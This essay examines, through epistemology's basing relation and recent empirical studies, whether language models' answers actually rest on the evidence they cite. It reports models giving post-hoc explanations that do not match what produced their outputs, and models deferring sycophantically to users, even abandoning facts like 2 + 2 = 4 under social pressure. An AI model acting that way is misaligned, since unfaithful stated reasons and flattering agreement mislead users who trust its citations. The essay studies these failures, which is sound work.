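# Whether Language Models' Stated Reasons Are Based on the Evidence They Cite

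## Having a reason and answering because of it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants built on language models answer questions and often cite evidence for their answers, such as a clause in a contract, a row in a table or a web page. A reader can check whether a cited passage supports the answer by reading the passage. It is harder to find out whether the model gave the answer *because of* the passage, since reading the passage can't settle that. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long debated the human version of this problem. They call the relation between a belief or act and the reason for which somebody holds or does it the *basing relation*.

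Suppose a bookkeeper pastes a ledger into a conversation with an assistant and says she thinks the firm paid a certain supplier's bill twice. The ledger lists two payments against the same invoice, one on 3 March and one on 17 March. The assistant answers "paid twice" and cites the two entries. The answer is true, and the entries are real and strongly support it. But the assistant might have answered "paid twice" because of the bookkeeper's remark alone, then cited whichever entries fitted. The reply would look the same even if the ledger had played no part in producing the answer.

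### The basing relation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the relation as holding between a reason and a belief if and only if the person holds the belief for that reason. This sounds close to circular, and much of the literature is an attempt to do better. The definition is meant to distinguish the good reasons that contribute to a person's being justified from those she merely has.

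Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, describes two jurors who hear the same evidence. One correctly concludes from it that the defendant is innocent. The other remains undecided, so he consults his horoscope, reads that he should see the best in people today, and also concludes that the defendant is innocent. Only the first juror believes this because of the evidence. In the usual terminology, the second juror has *propositional* justification, since he is aware of considerations that justify the belief, but lacks *doxastic* justification, since his belief is not based on them.

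A person can also have a reason for an action without acting because of it. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection that opens with his 1963 paper on reasons and causes, describes a driver approaching a turn who knows he ought to signal, knows that raising his arm is the way to do it, and raises his arm. Some philosophers held that a reason explains an action simply by fitting it into an intelligible pattern of this kind. Davidson replied that the pattern can be complete and still leave open why the driver raised his arm, since he might have been waving to somebody. The pattern omits the condition that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason".

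The ledger case is similar. The ledger in the conversation favours "paid twice", and the assistant answers "paid twice", but it doesn't follow that the assistant gave that answer because of the ledger. Davidson thought that acting because of a reason requires the reason to cause the action. By Moore's count, most epistemologists also treat basing a belief on a reason as causal. Rival accounts appeal to the person's judgement that the reason is a good one, or to her readiness to drop the belief if she loses the reason.

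### Causes, operative reasons and stated reasons

A belief can have a cause that is not the person's reason for holding it. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the literature on basing, illustrates this with two characters. Bobby thinks he will meet an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie. That is a terrible reason, but it is his reason. Jessie has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains her beliefs, but it is not her reason for holding them. The survey uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's term *operative reason* for what Bobby has and Jessie lacks. A model's operative reason is the reason, good or bad, on which its answer or act is in fact based.

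A model's answers also have causes that are not reasons. Assistants commonly choose each word by a weighted random draw, so when two answers are almost equally likely, chance can change the reply from "once" to "twice". The draw would then help explain the answer, but it would not be a reason to believe that the firm paid the bill twice.

The bookkeeper's remark is harder to classify than the lesion, which merely pushes the model toward an answer. The remark is testimony and provides some evidence, since a bookkeeper who thinks she paid a bill twice may well remember doing so. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) supports treating it that way. Its experiments added to factual questions an assertion in favour of an answer the model would otherwise have rejected, then tested whether deference to users and ordinary updating on new information behave alike and share internal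 mechanisms. The paper concludes that this kind of deference is ordinary updating gone wrong, in which the model gives the user's assertion more weight than it merits as evidence. If that is right, an assistant that answers "paid twice" because of the remark is answering for a reason, though a weak one, and then cites a much stronger one. The paper also warns that training this deference away could make models less responsive to context in general, presumably including evidence such as ledgers.

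A *stated reason* is the reason a model gives in its text, whether or not the model answered because of it. *Rationalization* (2017) describes an early system for explaining what an autonomous agent or robot does. Its builders planned to collect descriptions in ordinary language, pair each with the agent's situation and action at that moment, and train a network to translate from situation and action into what a person controlling the agent would have said. They stated that the resulting sentences need not reflect how the agent had decided. They hoped that people without a technical background would find such explanations easier to follow and would trust the agent more. Giving a reason for an answer or act that came about on other grounds is called *post-hoc rationalization*, and it was the goal of this project.

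A rationalization can cite a true and even strong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes *normative* reasons, which favour an action, from *motivating* reasons, which guide the person who acts. It gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but this Chancellor is corrupt and introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. She could quote the obesity figures in her speeches, and they would still be good reasons for the tax, though they did not motivate her. The assistant with the ledger may be in a similar position, but without the dishonesty. Its answer can come from the remark and its citation from the ledger without anything in the process aiming to mislead.

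Philosophers also recognise reasons that explain an action without being what the agent acted on. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether a theory of explainable AI should borrow from accounts of motivating reasons or of explanatory ones, and cites an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez in which John punches Peter. John's motivating reason is that Peter has betrayed him, and the explanatory reason is that John *knows* Peter has betrayed him. Similarly, in the ledger case, an answer could be based on the fact that the firm made two payments, while the model's access to the text of two entries is part of the explanation of how the answer came to be based on that fact. A person who asks an assistant "why?" usually wants to know what the answer was based on, while an engineer looking for a fault may want to know how the model came to give it.

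### What depends on the difference

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes the common view that a person who has good reasons for a belief but holds it on other grounds is not fully justified. Being right for a bad reason is a kind of luck, and it is unreliable. The juror with the horoscope would presumably have acquitted a guilty defendant that same morning.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies this standard to language models and argues that they fail it. He tested models on two engineering tasks. The first was compiler optimization, which is choosing how to translate a program so that it runs faster. The models' recommended changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct, and only 41% of the explanations matched what was happening in the machine. In one case a recommendation sped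 up the program, but not by reducing the memory delays that the model had named. The second task was hyperparameter tuning, which is choosing the settings of a learning algorithm. In this task, 90% of the explanations were correct, but only 60% of the actions worked. Chacón Sartori concludes that the link between explanation and action, the "because of", is absent.

That inference looks too quick, because an action can rest on an explanation even if the explanation is wrong and the action succeeds, or the explanation is right and the action fails. A woman who mishears the forecast and takes an umbrella has still acted on what she heard. A doctor can prescribe on the basis of a correct diagnosis and choose a drug that doesn't work. The scores measure whether explanations are correct and whether actions succeed. To learn whether the explanation affected the action, an experimenter would have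 to change the explanation and see whether the action changed. Chacón Sartori also reports that performance got worse as feedback accumulated, which he takes as a sign that the outputs don't rest on the evidence. This result is more relevant, but a system can use evidence badly. He grants that two task domains can show that something is possible but not how common it is.

What an answer is based on also affects whether it changes when the evidence does. Suppose the bookkeeper finds that the entry of 17 March was a clerical error and deletes it. If the assistant's answer was based on the ledger, it should change to "paid once", but if it was based on her remark, it may well stay at "paid twice", perhaps with a vaguer citation. This matters most when nobody is checking individual cases, such as when a firm runs the same assistant over several thousand invoices with a standing note that duplicate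 payments are a problem. However, an answer can be based on two reasons when either alone would have been enough (*overdetermination*). The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on basing compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the fifth could hold the table up. If "paid twice" is based on both the ledger and the remark in this way, removing the ledger leaves the answer unchanged, even though it was based partly on the ledger.

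*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want considerations that, if true, make the answer make sense, and seldom want a trace of the internal process. On this view, a language model supplies such considerations much as a person does, without access to its own mechanism. This seems right for a bookkeeper who is going to check the ledger herself. She can use the citation to find the relevant passage, and how the model came to choose it doesn't matter to her. She needs only *citation correctness*, which means that the cited passage supports the claim.

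Most readers don't open the ledger, though. They treat the citation as a sign that the assistant would have answered differently if the entries had been different. That inference requires *faithfulness*, meaning that the stated reason matches what determined the answer. The bookkeeper wanted a check on her suspicion, but if her remark produced the answer, the assistant has only repeated her suspicion and added a citation.

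It is easier to catch a model when the evidence it cites does not support its claim. *FIGS* (2026), an evaluation of how models give way to users over several turns of conversation, includes a user who is writing an exhibition panel about the plague of 1576 and wants it to present the period's lending as deliberate usury. Over the conversation, the model starts to describe the usury as documented in the ledgers, though the surviving records of instalments and forfeitures do not establish what the lenders intended. A historian can find this error by comparing the panel with the records, but the bookkeeper will find no discrepancy between "paid twice" and her ledger, because the ledger supports it.

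### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes its reply one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of one. At each step it uses its *context* and its *weights* to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The context is the text it can process at that moment: any standing instructions, the ledger, the bookkeeper's remark, and whatever it has already written of its reply. The weights are numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds to any context. Once the probabilities are computed, one piece is picked and added to the context, and the process repeats. In ordinary use, the context changes from one conversation to the next but the weights do not.

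To avoid reprocessing a long ledger for every new word, systems store *cached activations*, the internal results computed for earlier text, and reuse them. The results for each word depend on that word and the words before it, so the results for a sentence after the ledger can contain information from the ledger. The system uses all of these stored results when it writes later words.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* points out that these models run the same loop as other language models, with the justification made explicit. But the order of the text matters. If the assistant writes "paid twice" and then cites the entries, the citation cannot have contributed to the answer, because it did not exist yet. The ledger still could have, since it was in the context all along. If a chain of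 thought lists the two payments first, the list can contribute to the answer. The remark is still in the context too, so the order alone does not show whether the list did contribute.

Retrieved documents also become part of the context when a search program inserts them before the model answers, and the model then processes them like any other text. If a system looks for sources only after the model has answered, the passages it finds were not in the context when the model wrote the answer.

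### Where the evidence can be

So far the ledger has been in the context when the assistant answers. This is the simplest situation because the evidence is available word for word, and an experimenter can delete or alter an entry and compare the replies.

On a long task, the ledger may no longer be in the context when the assistant answers. Contexts have limited room, and some systems make space by *compaction*, which replaces earlier text with a shorter summary. A *surviving record* is text or an internal state that was produced from the evidence and remains after the evidence is gone. Examples are a note reading "two payments, 3 and 17 March" and cached activations that a system keeps after dropping the text. Records differ in how much they preserve. If the note reads only "paid twice", the assistant can repeat the conclusion and name the ledger as its source, but it cannot consult the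 dates or amounts.

Or the assistant may never have received the ledger in the conversation. Suppose the accounts belong to a charity that published them, and the page was in the model's training data. Training on that page changed the model's weights slightly, and training on a vast amount of other text, perhaps including a newspaper story about the double payment, changed the same weights. When asked about the bill, the model may answer "paid twice" and cite the published accounts. Its answer might depend partly on the accounts or entirely on the newspaper story, or it might be a guess based on how such stories usually go.

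## Whether a language model has beliefs that can rest on reasons

Philosophers usually define the basing relation as a relation between mental states. Moore counts a belief as one such state, and in the cases he considers, the reasons for a belief are other beliefs that are logically related to it. If a bookkeeper concludes from a ledger that the firm paid twice, her conclusion rests on her belief that there are two payments against one invoice. If a language model has no beliefs, then on this definition its answer can't rest on anything, however closely it follows the ledger.

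### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in a model's activations, which are lists of numbers. Researchers can't elicit honest forecasts from a model by paying for accuracy, as economists can with people, but they can inspect and alter every number inside it. They often use a *probe*, a small separate program trained to read some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting a pattern found this way as belief-like, and a pattern can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

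*Accuracy* requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on settled questions whose answers the model ought to know. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because in any usable set of settled facts, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, the same two philosophers examined probes that had scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

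*Coherence* requires that the state respects logic and treats paraphrases alike. A high value for "the firm paid twice" should come with a low value for "the firm did not pay twice". Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true, but a state can pass without tracking truth, since one that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

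*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the state works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this requirement as pragmatic, because researchers would have little use for a state they had to decode differently for every topic. They report weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction in the activations that marks truth seems to differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

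*Use* requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output. To test this, researchers can change the activations so that a true sentence registers as false, then check whether the model's verdicts become less accurate.

Of the four criteria, use matters most for basing, because a state could be accurate and coherent while having no effect on any answer. But none of the criteria concerns where the state came from. A belief that the firm paid twice could meet all four whether it arose from the ledger or from the bookkeeper's remark. Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing accuracy with reasonableness, which requires that the model's evidence support its beliefs well, but they set this aside mainly because it is much harder to test. They also leave open that no model has a state that meets the criteria, and they doubt that talk of belief would help in that case.

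In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) add a different kind of condition, that a state is a belief only if truth is the standard for it. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no states with this standard, since an inaccurate internal picture of the world would still serve its purpose if it improved the predictions. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this. Most assistants are trained on human ratings, which may reward truthfulness, but Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this training also makes models better at telling users what they want to hear.

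### The case for attributing beliefs

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use five conditions from philosophical theories of representation to argue that language models represent the world. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein count training as such a process. One of their examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read the contents of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

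*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers flipped a game-playing model's internal representation of one square on the board. The model's next move changed to suit the altered board. This is a simple case of what basing requires, since the move depended on an internal state and changed in a way that fit what the state represented.

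Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude, however, that language models have full beliefs. Belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have such dispositions suggestive in game settings but inconclusive overall. It is hard to describe a system as believing anything if its answers change with the wording of the prompt.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this stability by testing whether a model's outputs fit together as though a single degree of belief lay behind them. They did not examine what happens inside the model. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who has a hidden role), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case they made 16 separate requests, asking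 three times how likely something was, in different formats, and 13 times for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet.

They then inferred a number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For the yes-or-no decisions, their main equation is

logit Pr(yes to request *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where the logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). "Yes" becomes more likely than "no" once logit(*z*) passes −α*ⱼ*/β*ⱼ*, and a larger β*ⱼ* makes the switch sharper. The requirement that β*ⱼ* is positive means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Restrictions like this are essential, because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode any behaviour at all in a single number.

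For the test, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* in new cases from a model's probability reports and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the more capable of the nine models, the predictions put outputs in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variance. Predictions for small models were much less accurate. Replacing *z* with two numbers did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions also stayed accurate when the equation was fitted on two domains and applied to the third.

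Some of the requests described the same choice in different words. For example, an agent maximizing expected points should say "yes" above a probability of one third if a bet wins two points or loses one, and also if missing a case loses twice as many points as a false alarm. Weaker models treated such choices differently and were often more reluctant when the choice was described as a bet, while the strongest model largely treated them the same.

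Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several separate times, and sampled several probability reports after each. About half the variation in the reports for a case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. So the weights alone don't fix one belief per case, and it makes more sense to attribute the belief to a model together with a particular context. This fits the ledger case, where any belief about the invoice would have to form during the conversation.

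One doubt about measuring degrees of belief this way, which Millière and Buckner report, is that a model's stated confidence partly reflects the randomness of text generation. Smolin and Wilder's method partly answers this doubt, because it treats each output as a noisy sign of *z* and never equates the belief with a single reply. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The larger problem for basing is that *z* captures how outputs fit together but not what they are based on. A model that judged kidney risk from an irrelevant detail in the patient's record could give outputs that fit together just as well.

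### Whether activations can be reasons

Suppose researchers trace the answer "paid twice" to a pattern of activations and find that deleting the pattern changes the answer to "paid once". Moore gives four arguments against treating the equivalent pattern in a brain, neurons firing, as the basis of a person's conclusion. First, neurons firing are electrical and chemical events, which do not stand in logical relations to conclusions. Second, a person can call her reasons to mind but not the state of her neurons. Third, she can revise her reasons by thinking again, but she can't decide to change the timing of her neurons. Fourth, ordinary neural firing, considered merely as firing, is no more a reason than a brain lesion is. If these arguments are right, showing that the activation pattern caused the model's answer does not yet identify a reason for it.

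Moore concedes, however, that brain processes can *realize* reasons, and that a reason can produce a belief through them. He requires that the reason produce the belief because of how it supports the belief. He discusses a man who sees Silvia, gets rattled, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Silvia caused the belief but isn't its basis, because seeing her doesn't support any conclusion about his leg.

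Suppose a language model reads a ledger and answers that an invoice was paid twice. The pattern of activations behind the answer might switch on at any mention of duplicate payments and push the answer toward "twice" whatever the ledger contains. Or it might encode two payments against the invoice, and would have led to "once" if it had encoded one. Only the second pattern could realize a reason for the answer. An explanation in terms of activations is therefore relevant but incomplete until researchers show what the pattern represents as well as what it causes.

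Millière and Buckner explain how to check this in a simpler case, whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. Researchers train a probe to read the subject's grammatical number from the model's activations, then erase that information and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb forms. When the model makes a mistake without this intervention, they can check whether the activations wrongly encoded the subject as plural, correct them, and see whether the verb changes. Millière and Buckner add that these tests alone don't show that the activation pattern can be right or wrong about number. That requires a theory of what the pattern is for, which philosophers usually derive from the history of selection or learning that produced it.

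Someone could still object that activations aren't mental, whatever they encode. The functional reply is that the basing relation can hold for any state that plays the role of belief, meaning one that has content, can be changed by evidence, and guides answers and further inferences. Some accounts of reasoning require more, for example that the reasoner appreciate how her premises support her conclusion. Millière and Buckner note that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find these accounts too intellectually demanding, since they rule out much unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals.

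The functional reply needs limits, because a dictionary carries information about the world without believing any of it, as Hofweber and colleagues point out. Presumably a dictionary differs from a believer in that new evidence doesn't alter its entries and it draws no conclusions from them. The reply also won't satisfy Moore's demand that a person could, at least in principle, become aware of her reasons by reflecting. Whether models can report what moved them, or how much each consideration weighed, is a separate empirical question. Philosophers in the tradition of Robert Brandom would ask instead whether a model can take part in giving and asking for reasons. Still, the functional relation seems to be the one that matters to a bookkeeper who wants to know whether the model's answer would change if the ledger did.

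### Chacón Sartori's argument that model outputs lack a basis

Chacón Sartori also uses a functional standard, and he argues that models fail it. In both of his engineering tasks, the model repeatedly saw measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose an intervention and received the result. An action counted as successful if the outcome improved, and a hypothesis counted as correct if the measurements changed as it implied.

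| | Compiler optimization | Hyperparameter tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What was being improved | Ten benchmark programs | One small image classifier |
| Available interventions | 12 | 24 |
| What the model saw | Indirect hardware counters | Direct measures of training |
| Successful actions | 72% | 60% |
| Correct hypotheses | 41% | 90% |
| Gap | +31 points | −30 points |

Each loop ran for ten rounds. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. The two gaps differ by 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. Chacón Sartori reads the positive gap as success despite faulty explanations and the negative gap as sound diagnosis that doesn't guide action. He concludes from this that model outputs "systematically lack proper basing relations".

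He acknowledges that a measurement can coincidentally change as predicted and that a correct hypothesis can fail to show up in the measurements, so he puts an uncertainty of 10 to 15 points on the absolute scores. He also acknowledges that he did not vary how much the model could observe while holding the rest fixed, and that the two tasks differ in other ways, including how much reliable folklore about them the training data contained.

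Scoring hypotheses for correctness and actions for success can't show whether a hypothesis guided an action, and the overall rates don't show how often correct hypotheses and successful actions occurred together. If both rates cover the same tuning rounds, at least half of those rounds had both a correct diagnosis and a successful action, because 60% and 90% must overlap by at least 50%. The compiler figures are consistent with every correct hypothesis being followed by a successful action.

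Chacón Sartori answers the objection that two domains are too few by saying that one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. The reply is sound against the claim that coherent explanations are always trustworthy. But "model outputs systematically lack basing" is also a general claim, and examples of failure in two domains can't establish it.

Chacón Sartori's own explanation of his results also seems to allow that the model sometimes bases its outputs on reasons. He suggests that the tuning diagnoses were good because the model could observe the training directly and these signals dominated. If so, the diagnoses rested on the evidence. He suggests that the compiler actions succeeded because the model had absorbed sound rules of thumb in its own training, in which case the actions rested on those rules, though not on the reasons the model wrote down. He also discusses a master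 craftsman who can't say why she strikes where she does, and he holds that her actions are based on reasons because they come from her experience. He regards language models as her opposite, because they explain fluently but don't base their actions on reasons. His experiments can't distinguish such a model from one that acts from experience as she does and then adds a false explanation.

The average decline in performance as feedback accumulated is weak evidence that models can't base actions on feedback, because the change varied widely between programs. The compiler actions succeeded 33.3% of the time on average with five past rounds in view and 20.0% with ten, but the success rate for one program fell from 50% to 0% while another's rose from 0% to 40%.

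### A stable answer that later output depends on

Researchers can study basing in models without settling whether models have beliefs. They need an answer that stays the same when the question is reworded and that later output depends on. Suppose the assistant concludes "paid twice", then drafts a letter asking the supplier for a refund and flags the invoice in its monthly summary. If changing the conclusion to "paid once" would remove both the letter and the flag, the conclusion functions as a belief does for the bookkeeper. Even someone who reserves the word "belief" for conscious creatures can then ask whether the conclusion depends on the ledger or on her remark.

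Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models have answers this stable across different requests about the same case, but pressure from a user can still change a model's answers. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested 16 models on five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They offered no evidence against the claims, only general scepticism and appeals to the relationship with the user, and found conversations in which models reversed or suspended their initial answers. Some models agreed that they and the user were friends who should trust each other, then accepted the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Several newer models kept their initial answers for longer.

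Sokol and colleagues searched for conversations that would make a model give way, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. People also give up well-supported beliefs under social pressure, so giving way doesn't prove that the model never had a belief. But it is evidence about what the answer was based on. If an assistant switches from "paid twice" to "paid once" because the bookkeeper appeals to their friendship, and the ledger hasn't changed, its answer did not depend on the ledger alone.

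## Causal accounts of basing, applied to a model

Davidson argued in 1963, against the consensus, that acting because of a reason requires the reason to cause the action. Many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate. On their view, "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not mean that the decision caused the kneeling. Davidson held that something must distinguish a driver who raises his arm to signal from one who is only waving. His main argument that the difference is causal, according to the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, was that there is no real alternative.

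Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, gives a similar argument about belief. A master butcher sees that a scale reads 25 pounds, and he can also tell by eye that the slab of meat on it weighs about 25 pounds. He has two reasons for his belief about the weight but holds it for only one of them. Turri thinks something must explain why that one is the butcher's reason. He also thinks a reason must make a difference, so the scale reading wasn't the butcher's reason if it had no effect on whether he held the belief or how strongly. Causation would account for both points. Turri finds that the non-causal theories proposed so far do not, though he allows that someone may propose a better one.

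But something can help cause a belief without being the believer's reason for it. In *Basing is Conjuring*, Neta describes So-Hyun, who notices a hairless dog only because her friend Adede points at it and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun doesn't trust Adede about dogs. She believes the dog is a Chinese Crested because it looks the way she remembers the breed looking. Adede's remark helps explain why So-Hyun has the belief, but it isn't her reason for it. Similarly, the bookkeeper's remark might direct the assistant to one invoice among hundreds, and the two ledger entries might then lead it to "paid twice". An experimenter could test this by replacing the remark with a request to look at that supplier's invoice, which would direct the assistant to the same invoice without offering an opinion.

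### Producing an answer and sustaining it

A cause can produce a belief without sustaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a reason that sustains a belief to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. In *Knowledge and Evidence* (1989), Paul Moser proposed that a person's belief is based on a reason if it is sustained, in a normal way, by her accepting the reason and by her having associated it with the belief. To have made that association, she must at some time have been directly aware of the reason as supporting the belief. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, objects that this requirement is too strong. Someone who reads in an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots may realise only later that her belief was based all along on the textbook's reliability.

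This objection leaves the idea of a sustaining cause untouched. *Epistemic Reasons II* rejects the rival view, that the basis is whatever first caused the belief, because a person can lose her old basis and gain a new one. The bookkeeper may first suspect a double payment from memory, then check the bank statement and go on believing it because of the statement. (Whether a belief can still rest on evidence that its holder has forgotten is a separate dispute.)

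A language model has no obvious counterpart to a belief that persists overnight, but its earlier replies stay in the context. Suppose the assistant answers "paid twice" because of the remark, then advises the bookkeeper to write to the supplier. That advice could depend on the remark, the ledger or the earlier answer. If changing only the earlier answer to "paid once" reverses the advice, the earlier answer was sustaining the conclusion that the remark first produced.

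### Deviant causal chains

The best-known difficulty for causal accounts is the *deviant causal chain*, in which a reason causes a belief, but in the wrong way for the belief to be based on it. In Alvin Plantinga's standard example, which Moore discusses, seeing an acquaintance causes a man to spill tea on his leg, and the scald makes him believe that his leg hurts.

Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose an assistant agrees with its users more readily as a conversation gets longer. The bookkeeper gives her opinion and pastes in a forty-page ledger, and the added length alone changes the answer from "paid once" to "paid twice". Forty pages of delivery addresses would have had the same effect. The ledger caused the answer and happens to support it, but the answer isn't based on the ledger. The ledger's position could have a similar effect if it separates the question from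 a standing instruction to be sceptical of users' claims, since the separation alone might weaken the instruction.

So an experimenter who deletes the ledger and sees the answer change has not yet shown that the answer was based on the ledger. A better test is to replace the ledger with one of the same length, in the same place, that lists only one payment.

Turri argues that we can't exclude deviant chains just by requiring the reason to cause the belief directly, with no other mental state in between. In his example, Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted. Because of a random malfunction in his brain, this belief directly causes him to believe that the Patriots, an American football team, will win twelve games this season. The wilted lettuce is obviously not his reason for believing this.

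### Turri's manifestation of cognitive traits

Turri proposes instead that a reason is among a person's reasons for a belief if and only if its causing the belief manifests at least some of her *cognitive traits*. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting what other people say. Turri explains manifestation with two microwave ovens. In one, microwaves heat a cup of water until it boils. In the other, they set fire to a badly insulated wire, and the fire boils the water. Both ovens cause the water to boil, but the boiling manifests the oven's power to boil water only in the first case. He doesn't define manifestation further, because he thinks people already understand it well enough to sort such cases.

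In the tea case, the man's habit of believing that he is in pain when he feels pain operates at the last step. But Turri requires the whole causal relation, from the sighting to the belief, to manifest a trait, and the man has no disposition to treat the sight of this acquaintance as a sign that his leg hurts.

To apply this to the assistant, researchers would first need to find a stable disposition to answer from what ledgers contain. They could give the assistant many ledgers with different suppliers, dates and numbers of payments, and check whether its answers follow the entries. They would then need evidence that this disposition, rather than another, produced the answer "paid twice" in the bookkeeper's conversation.

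But some stable dispositions have nothing to do with evidence. An assistant that regularly agrees more in long conversations has a habit of forming answers in certain circumstances. Turri counts fallacious patterns of reasoning as cognitive traits, so it isn't clear what would keep this habit from counting as one.

Ye gives a human counterexample of this sort in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. Joe always runs when he believes he is late for class, and he always notices when he is running. He therefore has a reliable disposition to believe he is running when he believes he is late, but his lateness is not his reason for believing he is running. Turri could answer that the disposition isn't purely cognitive, because it works through Joe's bodily movement. Ye replies that ordinary inference also works through physical events, in the brain, so this answer would exclude ordinary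 inference too.

### Ye's causation caused by believing

On Ye's own account, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief and does so because the person believes the reason supports it. Joe's belief that he is running is not based on his being late, because he doesn't regard being late as evidence that he is running.

Ye requires the belief about support to explain why the reason has its effect, not just to be one more cause alongside the reason. Ye imagines somebody who thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the claim that she is perspiring. The two thoughts excite her, the excitement makes her perspire, and she notices that she is perspiring. Both thoughts helped cause her belief that she is perspiring, but the belief isn't based on the room being hot. To explain the role of the belief about support, Ye borrows a distinction from the philosopher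 Fred Dretske. Pressing a button on a computer mouse *triggers* a movement of the cursor, while the engineers who built the computer *structured* it so that pressing the button would have that result. On Ye's account, the reason triggers the new belief, and the belief about support is the structuring cause.

Researchers would have to find a state in the language model that represents two payments against one invoice as a double payment. They would then have to show that altering this state stops the ledger from affecting the answer, even though the assistant can still report both entries correctly.

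A simpler behavioural test follows from Neta's discussion of evidence that undermines the link between a reason and a belief without casting doubt on the reason. Suppose the bookkeeper adds that her software lists every payment twice, once when the money leaves the firm and once when it clears. The entries of 3 and 17 March are still accurate, but they no longer support "paid twice". If the assistant changes its answer, it is responding to whether the entries support the conclusion as well as to the entries. That would be good evidence of the sensitivity Ye has in mind, although a model could have that sensitivity without a separate belief about whether the entries support the conclusion.

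The main objection to Ye's account is that it makes basing too intellectual. Small children seem to believe things because of what they see, without any beliefs about what supports what. Ye replies that a belief about support needn't be conscious or put into words, and doubts that a two-year-old without any such belief properly bases her beliefs on experience. The objection is more serious for a model, because the obvious structuring cause of its answers is its training. Training could set the weights so that two entries lead to "paid twice" without creating any state that represents the entries as support. On Ye's account, such a model would not base its answers on the ledger, even if they reliably followed it.

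### McCain's interventionist conditions

In *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, McCain (2011) keeps the idea that a basis must be a direct cause, but defines direct causes by what would happen in ideal experiments. An *intervention* on a variable sets its value and affects the outcome only through that variable. Deleting a ledger from the context is only a rough example, because it also shortens the context, which could affect the answer separately.

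A variable is a *direct cause* of an outcome if some intervention on it would change the outcome, or its probability, with all other variables held fixed at some values. A variable is an *actual cause* if its actual value caused the actual outcome. To test for this, an experimenter may set the other causes to different values, as long as those changes alone would not have changed the outcome. McCain calls the permitted values the *redundancy range*. If changing the variable then changes the outcome, the variable is an actual cause.

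McCain illustrates the difference between direct and actual causes with a saboteur who plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device malfunctions, but a short circuit produces a spark, which starts a fire. The device is a direct cause in McCain's sense because, without the short circuit and the spark, whether there was a fire would depend on whether the device worked. It isn't an actual cause, because the spark started this fire. The short circuit is an actual cause but not a direct one, because it can affect the fire only through the spark.

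On McCain's account, a person's belief at a given time is based on a set of reasons if and only if these conditions hold at that time:

1. *Directness*: each reason in the set is a direct cause of the belief.
2. *Actual causation*: each reason in the set is an actual cause of the belief.
3. *Sufficiency*: if all the direct causes outside the set were switched off and the reasons stayed as they are, the person would still have the belief.

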